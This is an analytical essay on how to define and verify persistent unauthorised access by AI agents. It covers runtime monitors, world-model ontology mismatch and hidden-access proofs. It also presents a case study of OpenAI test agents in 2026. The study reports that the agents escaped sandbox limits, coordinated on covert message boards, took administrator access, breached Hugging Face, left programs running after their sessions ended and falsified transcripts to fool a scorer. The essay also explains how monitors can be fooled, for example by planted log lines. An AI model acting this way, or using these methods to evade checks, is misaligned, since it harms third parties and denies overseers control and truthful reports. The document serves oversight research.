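A monitor that estimates the probability of a violation can let work continue while the risk is small. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) estimates the risk of a future fault from partial observations, in models that include both probabilities and unpredictable choices. Some violations will still get through, and the estimate is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model, which nobody can measure reliably for an agent that may be working against its overseers.

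Administrators can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing at random which machines to rebuild. An agent that knows they will rebuild nine of the ten machines in order of serial number will put K on the tenth. If K cannot move and they instead choose the nine at random after the agent has placed it, they have a 90% chance of removing it, wherever it is. Deleting J and T as well brings the total to eleven operations and ends access with probability 0.9, without any assumption about the agent's habits.

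### Replaying recorded attacks through a monitor

The methods above help little if the logs lack the facts that a predicate depends on. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked what existing logs can support, using only replays of recorded runs from published benchmarks. In one benchmark, AgentDojo, attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Another, STAC, contains 483 attacks in which the individual tool calls look harmless but together cause harm.

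The researchers wrote five temporal rules, each forbidding one kind of action unless an approval comes first. The rules cover deletion, disabling protections, payments, sending data to others, and changes to devices or settings.

| Recorded runs | Runs that broke a rule |
|---|---|
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

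Four monitoring programs, including one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347 STAC attacks, so a software fault is unlikely to explain the results. The rules raise false alarms too often for automatic blocking, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend using them only to select runs for human review. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs.

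Warnings often came late as well. In the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of cases, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. When a rule fired early, the median lead was one tool call. In STAC, only 11.8% of attacks triggered a rule before the final step.

Much of the imprecision comes from the lack of recorded approvals in the logs. None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs from AgentDojo contains an explicit approval, and only six of the 483 STAC attacks do. Without approvals, a rule that forbids payments "unless an approval comes first" flags every payment. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

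Better record-keeping alone would not have fixed this, because each AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, and the user never has a chance to approve a proposed action. In τ-bench, another benchmark, agents must ask users to confirm changes, and in 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs the user gives permission before the change. But τ-bench doesn't include attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

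Neither AgentDojo nor STAC records timestamps or structured changes of state, so Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test rules about elapsed time. One rule allows an agent to export data only within 24 hours of consent. The monitor accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. No monitor could tell these two runs apart using a log that lists only the order of events.

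A monitor for persistent access would have the same gaps. To check whether a current grant covers a token, it needs a record of who approved the token and when the approval expires. To check whether J reappeared after an administrator deleted it, it needs the state before and after each action. Kekatos and colleagues propose that every logged event have twelve fields, including a time, an approval identifier, the state before and after, and whether the information comes from a trusted source.

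The field for trust matters because an attacker may be able to write part of the log. In one test, a more precise rule flagged a payment only if its recipient had not appeared in earlier account data. This reduced false alarms on banking tasks from 44% to 24%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70%. The researchers then planted one line that made the attacker look like a known recipient, and 94% of the previously flagged runs passed. When they changed the rule to trust a recipient only if the name came from a lookup the agent itself had requested, the planted line no longer worked, and detection and false alarm rates stayed the same. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still get past the rule.

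## When the world model lacks the concepts in the predicate

Better logs help only if the world model has variables for what they record. In a hand-written model, an engineer chooses variables such as *valid* and *done* and writes the predicate in terms of them. A model learned from data may describe the same server with 500 unnamed numbers. The specification still refers to "access" and "authorised", so someone must work out which combinations of numbers correspond to those words. The set of things and properties that a model distinguishes is called its ontology, and if no combinations correspond well, the result is an ontology mismatch.

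### Missing, scattered and shifting concepts

A world model may lack a distinction that the predicate needs. Suppose it records only the account, machine and time of day for each login. On Monday an agent logs in at 02:00 to run a backup that an administrator approved. The administrator withdraws the approval on Tuesday, but the agent logs in at 02:00 on Wednesday and runs the backup again. The model records the same values for both logins, so any predicate written in its variables must either forbid the approved login or permit the unauthorised one. More records of the same kind would not help, because they would still omit approvals.

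A variable missing from the world model is in one respect worse than an action hidden from the monitor. The monitor can return "unsettled" when it cannot observe a variable that the model includes, but when the model lacks the variable, the monitor returns a definite verdict with no warning that it may be wrong.

The model may also contain the information, but spread over many variables. Suppose it encodes whether the agent can log in across 40 of its 500 numbers. An engineer notices that number 17 is high during most of the agent's logins and uses it to define *access*. But number 17 is high only when the agent has a valid token. If the agent loses the token but keeps a connection open, number 17 is low and the verifier wrongly reports that the agent has no access.

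Even a good correspondence between a number in the world model's state and a real-world concept can break down when engineers retrain the model. Suppose the 17th number was above 0.5 exactly when the agent could log in, but after retraining it tracks how busy the login server is. The formula still has a truth value in every state, so the verifier continues to produce valid proofs, but they are now about server load. A review of the specification would not reveal this, because the formula has not changed. People would have to compare the predicate with known cases again after every retraining.

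### The condition for a sound abstraction

Every model leaves things out, so people need to know which omissions are safe. Dalrymple and colleagues give a condition. Let X be the set of detailed states, with dynamics f : X → ΔX, and let A be the smaller set of abstract states, with dynamics g : A → ΔA. An abstraction relation a : X → 𝒫A links each detailed state to the abstract states that describe it. The abstraction is sound if

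f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

We read each side from left to right. On the left, the real system takes a step and we describe the result in the model's terms. On the right, we describe the current state in those terms, then the model takes a step. The symbol ⪯ means that the right side must cover everything on the left. If we ignore probabilities and give each real state a single description, the condition is that whenever the real system can go from x to x′, the model can go from a(x) to a(x′).

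This condition concerns only how states change. A proof about a forbidden predicate needs a further condition on the predicate itself. If *bad* is true of the real states that people want to avoid, its abstract version must be true of every description that fits at least one of them:

bad′(α) = ∃x : α ∈ a(x) ∧ bad(x)

The abstract predicate is then a sound over-approximation. Because the abstraction is sound, if a real trace ends in a bad state, the descriptions of its states form a trace that the model allows, and bad′ is true at the end of that trace. So if a verifier covers every trace in the model and finds none that reaches bad′, no real trace reaches *bad*.

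The argument fails if bad′ is true only of descriptions that fit nothing but bad states. The model may still contain the counterpart of a harmful trace, but the verifier will classify that counterpart's last state as harmless.

### A false proof about a hidden key

Suppose a key is *active* if it is in the folder where the login program looks for keys, *hidden* if it is in some other file, and *deleted* if no copy exists. The agent can move a key from the folder to another file and back, but nobody can restore a deleted key. The engineers built their model from scans of the folder, so it has only two states, *present* for an active key and *absent* for a hidden or deleted one.

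The specification makes two demands once the agent's plan has ended: that no key exists, and that the key never returns to the folder. One plan hides the key and another deletes it. What the verifier can prove depends on how the model treats *absent*:

| Treatment of *absent* | Hiding plan: "no key exists" | Hiding plan: "the key never returns" | Deleting plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| An absent key stays absent, and *absent* means that no key exists. | False proof | False proof | Correct proofs of both |
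| An absent key may return, but *absent* still means that no key exists. | False proof | No proof | Correct proof of "no key exists" only |
| An absent key may return, and *absent* means that a key may exist. | No proof | No proof | No proof of either |
| The model has separate states for hidden and deleted keys. | No proof | No proof | Correct proofs of both |

The "false proofs" are logically valid, but their conclusions are untrue of the real server. In the top row, the model violates the soundness condition because a real key can go from hidden to active, but the model has no matching step from *absent* to *present*. Adding that step makes the dynamics sound, but the verifier still wrongly proves that no key exists, because the label for *absent* doesn't account for the hidden keys that state covers. Correcting the label removes the false proof, but the verifier then rejects the agent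 that actually deleted its key. The verifier can accept one plan and reject the other only if the model includes a new distinction.

A revocation game also needs a condition on the revoker's operations. Suppose a model merges "key on the company's machine" with "key on the supplier's machine" and lets the revoker delete the key in the merged state. The verifier then finds a revocation cost of one, even if the key is on the supplier's machine, where the revoker can't delete it. An abstract operation should count only if the revoker can carry it out in every actual state that the merged state covers.

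### De Blanc's ontological crises

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its own model of the world. If the agent adopts a better model, the old goal may have no clear meaning there, which the paper calls an ontological crisis. For example, an agent that uses a classical model of physics may have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that contains no atoms as such, it needs another way to evaluate its goal.

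The same crisis can arise for a predicate, which is in effect a goal with only two values. The proposed solution is to build a map φ from states of the new model to probability distributions over states of the old one. To evaluate a new state, the agent translates it with φ and applies the old goal to the result. A computer chooses φ, together with a map in the other direction, so that each model predicts the other's transitions and sensor readings as accurately as possible.

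In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns there are five positions. The best map from ten runs of a search program matches the new ends with the old ends and splits the new middle position almost evenly between the two old inner positions. The translated goal is still to stand at the right end, as one would hope.

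The split matters more when the predicate describes something forbidden. If the old specification forbade the third of the four positions, its translation has the value 1 at the fourth of the five new positions and 0.496 at the middle one. A verifier that rounds each value to 0 or 1 would permit the middle position, even though, under the map, it could be the forbidden one. An over-approximation would forbid both the middle and fourth positions.

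The method uses only the two models' transitions and sensor readings, so it cannot recover a distinction that affects neither, such as whether someone approved a login by phone. De Blanc also acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, covers only models with finitely many states, and would take too much computation for large ones.

Defining an agent's goal in terms of sensor readings would keep the goal meaningful when the agent's world model changes. One objection is that the readings are only a proxy for what people care about, and the agent may manipulate them. If a company defined access as "an entry in the login records", the predicate would be stable, but an agent could make it false by deleting the entry.

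### Ontology identification

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies the harder case in which a machine has learned the model and nobody designed its ontology. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. To forecast the video after a thief tampers with the camera, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Another part, the reporter, learns to use the predictor's internal variables to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

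People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters do equally well on these:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human concepts and reports where the diamond is.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video, and reports that.

If we ask whether an agent still has access, the direct translator reports whether it does, while the human simulator reports what administrators would conclude from their logs. The two disagree when the agent has hidden its access well, which is when people most need a correct answer.

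Penalising complexity might favour the direct translator, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only definitions of the relevant concepts. But translation becomes more complicated as the predictor grows, and Christiano and colleagues argue that simulation may eventually be simpler. They found a penalty on computing time more promising, because a translator can reuse computation the predictor has already done. This approach would need training cases hard enough to give the translator a clear advantage, and they left open whether people could construct such cases.

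The Alignment Research Center (ARC) report uses "ontology identification" for the case where the predictor is a probabilistic model that corresponds somehow to the human one, and the difficulty is finding the correspondence. The predictor might describe atoms where people describe diamonds, or use broad social patterns without representing individual people. ARC worries most about "messy" mismatches, where the machine's variables differ from ours without being more or less detailed. It describes learning to map between an AI's model and a human's as the core difficulty.

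They hoped in 2021 for significant progress within a year. The clearest later result, from Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, is negative. They consider an evaluator who gives perfect feedback during training but would make mistakes in some other situation. They prove that if a training method does not favor some agents that perform optimally in training over others, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally in training simulates the evaluator.

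The theorem does not rule out methods for looking inside the agent, and Friedl and colleagues suggest trying them. But they assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables, so even their negative result does not address ontology mismatch. They ask what an honest answer would be if the question refers to a variable with no counterpart in the agent's model.

More encouraging evidence suggests that the information is at least present. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises research in which language models could often estimate whether their own answers were correct, and simple probes of a model's internal activity recovered information about what is true. But researchers can score such a probe only on questions whose answers they know, so a probe that tracks what is true could get the same score as one that tracks what a careful person would believe.

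A finite set of examples may also not settle what a concept means. In *implications of automated ontology identification*, a forum discussion, one participant asks where information about human values would come from if a program could correctly extend human concepts from a finite, narrow set of answers to factual questions. Another replies that it would come from assuming that a true boundary exists and from repeatedly generalising cautiously. For "access", a company would have to supply that boundary itself, and its examples of ordinary logins may not settle whether a forgotten connection counts.

 

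### Hand-built models and learned classifiers

The safest way to avoid a mismatch is to write the model by hand, with the specification's concepts as its variables. This assumes that engineers understand the system and can control or predict its surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues point to hand-built models for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. They consider this approach the best for understanding what a model assumes and where it applies, but doubt that it can produce accurate enough models of very complex systems, such as human users or the world economy.

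For predicates about access, a hand-built model works better for the server's token checks than for deciding whether access was "authorised", because the recorded grants may omit approvals that people gave by phone.

Another remedy is to train a classifier, a program that learns to recognise a concept from labelled examples, and use its output as an atomic proposition. Dalrymple and colleagues describe specifications structured as logical formulas with neural networks as their basic terms. Existing logics let a verifier evaluate such formulas, but they do not show that a network's boundary for "unauthorised access" matches the one people intended.

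The classifier's error therefore has to enter the guarantee. Suppose that whenever unauthorised access occurs in a run, the classifier has a probability of at most m of missing it. If the verifier proves that the classifier raises an alarm with probability at most q, the probability of unauthorised access is at most

q / (1 − m)

With q = 0.008 and m = 0.2, the bound is 0.01. But m must hold for the runs the agent will produce. If the agent finds a form of access that the classifier misses 99% of the time, the bound rises to 0.8. Testing on ordinary runs can't rule this out, because a proxy that works well in normal conditions may fail once an agent optimises against it.

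### Judging by the most cautious plausible translation

A verifier can keep several translations instead of choosing one, and act on the most cautious one that is still plausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops the mathematics for this and compares it to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. If nobody knows which, the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is a safe upper bound. To keep absurd theories from dominating, the verifier weights each theory by its posterior probability, which is how plausible it is given the data so far. The uncertainty about theories includes uncertainty about what the specification means.

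Suppose three readings of "the agent keeps access" are in play after some plan:

| Reading | Posterior probability | Probability that the agent keeps access |
|---|---|---|
| A valid token remains. | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Any working access artifact remains. | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| An artifact remains, or an administrator would grant a new one on request. | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The weighted average is 0.102. The cautious rule ranks the readings by plausibility and keeps a reading if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that reading and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.1, the rule drops the broadest reading, and the bound is 0.20. With α = 0.009, it keeps all three, and the bound is 0.90.

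Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the correct theory's prior probability, the correct theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. If the correct reading has a prior probability of 0.2 and people accept a δ of 5%, α must be below 0.01 for this guarantee to apply. The guarantee therefore supports the bound of 0.90 but not the bound of 0.20.

This assumes that the correct theory is among the candidates. If none of them distinguishes approved from unapproved access, choosing the most cautious one doesn't guarantee safety. Data also can't separate theories that predict the same observations. The paper's example is "harm has occurred" and "harm has been recorded", which make identical predictions as long as the recording works. If the recording fails, the data favour the wrong theory, because they come from the recorder. A small enough α keeps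 both theories in the set until the recording fails, and a system could avoid the first act of tampering if the correct theory counts tampering as harmful.

In the paper's small demonstration, an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown rewards, and an episode ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a threshold. The test used 1,024 candidate reward rules and 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps. With α near 0, the safety rule blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. It blocked few actions when α was near 1, and the agent often died. The paper's open problems include how to limit this overcaution and how to turn a specification in ordinary language into candidate readings.

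### Learned models with a measured error

A learned model can also come with an estimate of how much it differs from the real environment. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* describes research that bounds the differences in transition probabilities and rewards. These bounds allow approximate verification of neural network policies. Current estimates are conservative and often assume that the data keep coming from the same distribution or that the agent has explored every state.

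That assumption fails when the agent changes its behaviour. In the paper's example, a delivery robot trains mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and later discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but it has no data on the forklifts there. The paper proposes updating the error estimate as the robot collects data, and marking the shortcut as uncertified until the estimate has been updated. This remains a research goal.

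A world model can also predict transitions and rewards with little error and still lack a distinction the predicate needs. If approved and unapproved logins lead to the same next states and rewards, a model can merge them with a measured error of zero. The error measure can detect this loss only if it includes the label *authorised*.

The remedies therefore suit different mismatches:

| Remedy | Missing distinction | Scattered concept | Shifted meaning |
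|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built model | Engineers can add a variable. | Engineers write the definition. | The risk arises when the real system changes. |
| Learned classifier | It helps only if its inputs differ. | It can combine many variables. | It needs retraining and new tests. |
| Most cautious translation | It helps only if a candidate has the distinction. | It helps if a candidate is right. | It helps if new data separate the candidates. |
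| Measured error | It helps only if the measure includes the label. | It does not locate the concept. | Repeated measurement may reveal the change. |

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

A capable agent might seem to offer a way round all this, since it must already understand its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of that claim. It considers an agent that can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals, and whose probability of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can query the agent's policy can then estimate the probability P of each transition in the environment, with an error of at most

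√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In this method, we give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which it pursues. Suppose we want to know how often a server grants a request for a token. We could let the agent aim either for more than k grants in 100 requests or for k or fewer. If it switches from one goal to the other when k is about 90, the server grants about 90% of requests.

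For P = 0.9, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.045. For P = 0.001 and the same n and δ, the bound is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so even a very capable agent's choices may not reveal a rare route back into a server. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the average error fell as agents learned to handle longer goals, even though they failed completely at some goals. A companion result shows that nothing can be recovered from an agent that cares only about the immediate next state.

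The proof assumes that the agent observes the whole state, that the transition probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. Permanently revoking access violates the third assumption, because no sequence of actions can restore access. Richens and colleagues note that it is unclear what an agent must learn about hidden variables, and they make no claim about what the agent "knows".

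The method starts from a given list of states and recovers only the probabilities of moving between them. It may show that state 7 leads to state 12 with probability 0.3, but not whether state 12 counts as access. Suppose an agent logs in every night to identical servers at two companies, and only one company has approved this. The agent's policy and the recovered probabilities are the same at both, so we can't use them to tell which login is authorised.

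## The OpenAI agents' access in June and July 2026, judged by each definition

In the examples so far, the modeller knew which artifacts existed and how they could restore one another. OpenAI knew neither in the summer of 2026, when AI agents it was testing repeatedly gained access it had not approved. Enough is now public to work out what result each definition would have given at each date.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a test called ExploitGym in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection. Agents installed software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally and that could fetch files from outside. Many of them logged in to it with the same credential.

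In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI and wrote their own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It covers June 26 to July 13, but almost all its evidence dates from July 7 or later. The investigators took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

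### What the agents did

On May 12, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Other agents began leaving notes too, and the notes became a message board. By May 26, agents had found a way to make the service contact the internet for them.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run used a flaw in the service to turn the shared credential into administrator access. They created a lasting account and installed plugins that let them run commands on the service. The main text of OpenAI's report mentions one account, while its table of events lists two, created nine minutes apart.

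Heavy use by the agents crashed the service late on July 4. On July 5, responders found an unauthorised account and the plugins, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. At 01:16 UTC on July 6 they brought a rebuilt service online. They had blocked the flaw they knew about and stopped giving new research workloads the shared credential. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

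At 00:06 on July 8, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw in the rebuilt service. Later that day they started a new message board, this time by writing messages in folder names. From July 11 to 13, they entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using credentials they had found on the public internet and flaws in the company's software. They ran commands on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

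On July 13, agents regained administrator access to OpenAI's package service through another flaw. Six days later, agents running a different model found signing material that earlier agents had left in stored files and used it to gain administrator access again.

### Dates against predicates

In this table, "access" means an unapproved ability to reach the internet through the package service or to act as its administrator. The length of absence, h, is measured from when the rebuilt service came online. The survival column treats all agents in OpenAI's research environment as one subject and covers only the revocation attempt that OpenAI made.

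| Date | Unapproved artifact present? | Access survived the July 5–6 revocation? | Same account survived? | Same group regained the same ability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 to July 4 | Yes, an account and later plugins | No revocation yet | No revocation yet | It had not lost it |
| July 6 | None known | Not so far | No | No |
| July 8, 00:06 | None known | Internet: yes, if h is two days or more | No | Internet: yes, if copies of one model form a group |
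| July 11–12 | Yes, including stolen credentials on the message board | As on July 8 | No | Access to Hugging Face's production systems was new |
| July 13 | Yes | Administrator: yes, if h is eight days or more | No | Administrator: yes, if copies of one model form a group |
| July 19 | Yes, signing material in stored files | As on July 13 | No | Administrator: yes, only if the group can include another model |

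We inferred the "No" in the account column from Wijk and colleagues' report that the rebuilt service was freshly initialised, which means it should not have contained the June accounts. In its July 20 cleanup, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Its timeline gives a creation date for only one of them, July 19, so we can't tell how long the other 21 had existed.

### Why the verdicts differ

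A check for the June account would have passed on July 8, even though agents were already back on the internet. They did not need the account because they had found another flaw. According to OpenAI, the new message board did not require a login, so revoking credentials could not have stopped the agents from using it.

Under the artifact definition, unapproved stored objects make access persistent. This definition would also have missed the return of internet access, because a flaw in the service's own software is not an object that the agents created, and nobody has identified a leftover object that they used. The next day, agents obtained tokens that were valid for a year. The tokens count as persistent access under this definition, just as the June administrator account does, even though they gave only anonymous access and the agents failed when they then tried to become administrators.

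It works much better for July 19. Like key K in the earlier example, the signing material let whoever held it make new administrator credentials at any time. Agents didn't need to keep an account or a running program, and anyone could read the stored files without logging in. A check for signing material could have found it before the second group of agents did.

Under the revocation-survival definition, whether the access was persistent depends on what else the revoker could have done. OpenAI had stronger options on July 5 than the ones it chose. On July 20 it blocked ExploitGym from running, denied research workloads all outbound network access and cut them off from the package service, which it later removed from that environment. OpenAI could take these steps without knowing which flaw the agents would use next. If the reference revoker is allowed to take them, the access was probably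 not persistent.

If the revoker must keep the evaluations and the package service running, the published evidence doesn't settle whether the agents' access counts as persistent. The agents had already used different flaws on June 26, July 8 and July 13, and nobody has shown that a repaired service would have kept them out.

The result also depends on the unit of h. Internet access returned almost 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, so the revocation succeeded if h is one day. But the earliest transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined begin at about 21:00 on July 7, about three hours before agents regained access. Some evaluation agents may have started earlier, but OpenAI had paused the evaluations for much of those 47 hours. Measuring h in agent actions instead of hours would better show how briefly the revocation held the agents back.

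Hugging Face revoked the agents' access on July 13, and some of them noticed that their keys no longer worked. But a large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped running at about 01:30 on July 12. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended those runs, but don't know why. Hugging Face therefore faced a much smaller group than it would have a day and a half earlier, so its success is only weak evidence that the lockout would have worked then.

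We also can't tell whether every stolen credential stopped working that day. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI does not say how many others there were or whether any still worked.

### Who counts as the agent

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main July message board by July 13. These agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the predicate applies to a single running copy of an agent, hardly any of this access was persistent, because each run ended within days.

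The access outlasted the individual agents that obtained it. The agent that started the main board later met another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and gave it a file of notes. That second agent went on to direct hundreds of others. Another agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for everyone. Some agents left programs that would report to the board after their own runs ended, so that others could learn how ExploitGym scored answers.

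Defining the subject by its credential works badly here, because the shared credential made many unrelated workloads look like one user. Defining it by model is too narrow, because about 95% of the agents involved ran the internal research model but the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. One GPT-5.6 agent took a Hugging Face credential from the board and used it to read protected data.

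A better rule groups agents by what they can pass to one another, like the islands in the take-grant model. Every agent that could read the board could use any credential posted there, so a verifier should count all of them as one side in the revocation game. It can also assume that they cooperate perfectly, which is a sound over-approximation of agents that sometimes overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to wait. Treating the group as one side also means the verifier doesn't need to identify who wrote each message, which is useful because anyone could post under any name. On July 13, one agent accidentally impersonated another, and 19 agents then published cryptographic keys and began signing messages.

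But this rule separates the June agents from the July agents. OpenAI told the investigators that the rebuild had erased the old messages, so the July agents apparently had nothing from June to read. Some doubt remains because OpenAI's timeline shows agents exchanging messages on a "second" copy of the package service on June 17 and has no entry on what happened to that copy. If the old messages were gone, training is the only known link between the two groups.

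### Whether training can preserve access

OpenAI says it trained the agents behind the July 8 message board while the earlier board and the unintended internet access existed. It used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward. OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. The overall rate of unapproved communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

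The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, might therefore count as an access artifact. They are a stored object, and they can restore access if they contain a learned way back in. On this view, the responders on July 5 removed the account and the plugins but left the weights, the equivalent of K, untouched. By July 23, OpenAI had shut down most workloads using that family of models and locked down the weights. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

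There is little evidence that the July agents remembered a particular method. The new board used folder names, while the old one used files. Wijk and colleagues describe the new board's founder discovering by experiment that it could create folders, then taking about seven hours to think of using them for messages. The founder was unaware of a smaller board that other agents had started earlier that day. Agents who came across the main board often expressed astonishment ("We've found other agents!"). Their behavior looks more like a learned habit of searching shared systems for help than such a memory. But the investigators could not question the model, and examining its training was outside their remit.

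To help separate the two explanations, OpenAI could take a version of the model saved before May 12, give it the same tasks and a copy of the rebuilt service, and measure how quickly it got back online. If it took no longer than the July agents, exposure to the earlier board probably made little difference. Neither report describes such a test.

Users of the artifact definition have to decide whether weights belong on the list. If weights count whenever they give an agent any skill that could help it find a flaw, every capable model is an access artifact and the predicate is almost always true. A narrower rule would count the weights only if the agent could not have regained access within h steps without the training in question. That rule requires a comparison like the one above, so a verifier could not check it from a single state.

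The question does not arise under the revocation-survival definition, because finding a new flaw is one of the agents' possible replies, wherever they learned to do it. The modeller must still decide how many unknown flaws to allow. If there is no limit, only a revoker who can stop the agents or cut all their connections is sure to succeed.

### What OpenAI could see at the time

OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what was happening:

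| Date | What was visible | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of disallowed internet access. | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident were unaware of the board. |
| June 27 | An alert flagged agents scanning the network. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other systems. | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. |
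| July 5 | An alert followed the crash. Responders found the account and plugins. | They revoked credentials and rebuilt the service. |
| July 8–13 | OpenAI mentions no alert. | The evaluation continued. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion. | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was affected. |
| July 19 | An alert at 12:03 flagged unusual use of the package service's identities. | Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. |

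On June 27 the agents had held administrator access for less than a day. A monitor with the responders' information could already have concluded that agents were communicating without approval. It would probably have judged administrator access "unsettled", since OpenAI reports finding the unauthorised account only on July 5. A list of the service's accounts might have settled the question. Staff kept the evaluation running because they judged that the activity they had found did not require stopping it, so better detection alone might not have helped.

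On July 19 the response was too slow. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempts to stop the evaluation, agents read 956 secrets from a storage service, took control of an underlying machine and created another administrator account. A precursor that became true at 12:03 would have needed a lead time of well over five hours to protect those secrets. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

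OpenAI also says its current monitoring, which reads agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after improving its monitors with hindsight, and Wijk and colleagues did not set out to check the company's claims.

### Transcripts that agents had altered

A monitor that relies on transcripts can also be misled, because some agents learned to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The transcript would show a different command from the one the system ran, or a false result. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. They could not rule out subtler cases, but they found no agent that had managed to rewrite earlier parts of its transcript.

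Nearly all the transcripts behind the 7% figure came from agents that had used the message board between July 7 and 13, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. The figure doesn't measure how common falsification was among the others, in June or after July 13. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught it.

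The agents' stated aim was to fool ExploitGym's automated scorer, which they believed would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the hidden string. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so they could have passed by submitting strings they had already worked out by cheating. But a false entry misleads a monitor whatever its purpose, so the monitor has to treat anything an agent could have hidden behind it as another unobserved action. The agents' method required visible preparation, so the monitor could limit this extra doubt to what came afterward.

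OpenAI says that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read, but Wijk and colleagues say that the transcripts OpenAI gave them contain outputs that agents had changed. Both could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a separate record, but neither report explains the difference. We therefore can't tell whether a monitor using OpenAI's own logs would have detected what those agents actually did.

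## Where the predicate and the intended concept come apart

A verifier can evaluate a predicate correctly and still return a verdict that people would reject. The competing definitions of persistent access gave different verdicts on the OpenAI agents, and even a single definition can fail to match what people mean in much simpler cases. Some of these errors are obvious once someone thinks of the right example, but others matter only when a planner searches for plans that the predicate permits.

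### Six boundary cases

Suppose a company counts access as persistent if its reference revoker has no sure way to end it for at least a week using three operations.

| Case | Intuitive judgement | Formal verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A backup service runs five separate copies so that it survives failures. | Acceptable | Persistent |
| An agent has a valid key on a supplier's machine, where the revoker cannot delete it, but has never used the key. | Not a problem, since nothing has happened | Persistent |
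| Whenever an agent loses its account, an administrator willingly gives it a new one. | Not persistent, unless the agent deceived the administrator | Persistent |
| Three deletions would end an agent's access, but nobody knows that it has any. | Persistent | Not persistent |
| One deletion would end an agent's access, but a job erases the company's records if the agent's hourly signal stops. | Worse than ordinary persistent access | Not persistent |
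| One command would end an agent's access, but the company cannot pay its staff without the agent. | Persistent in practice | Not persistent |

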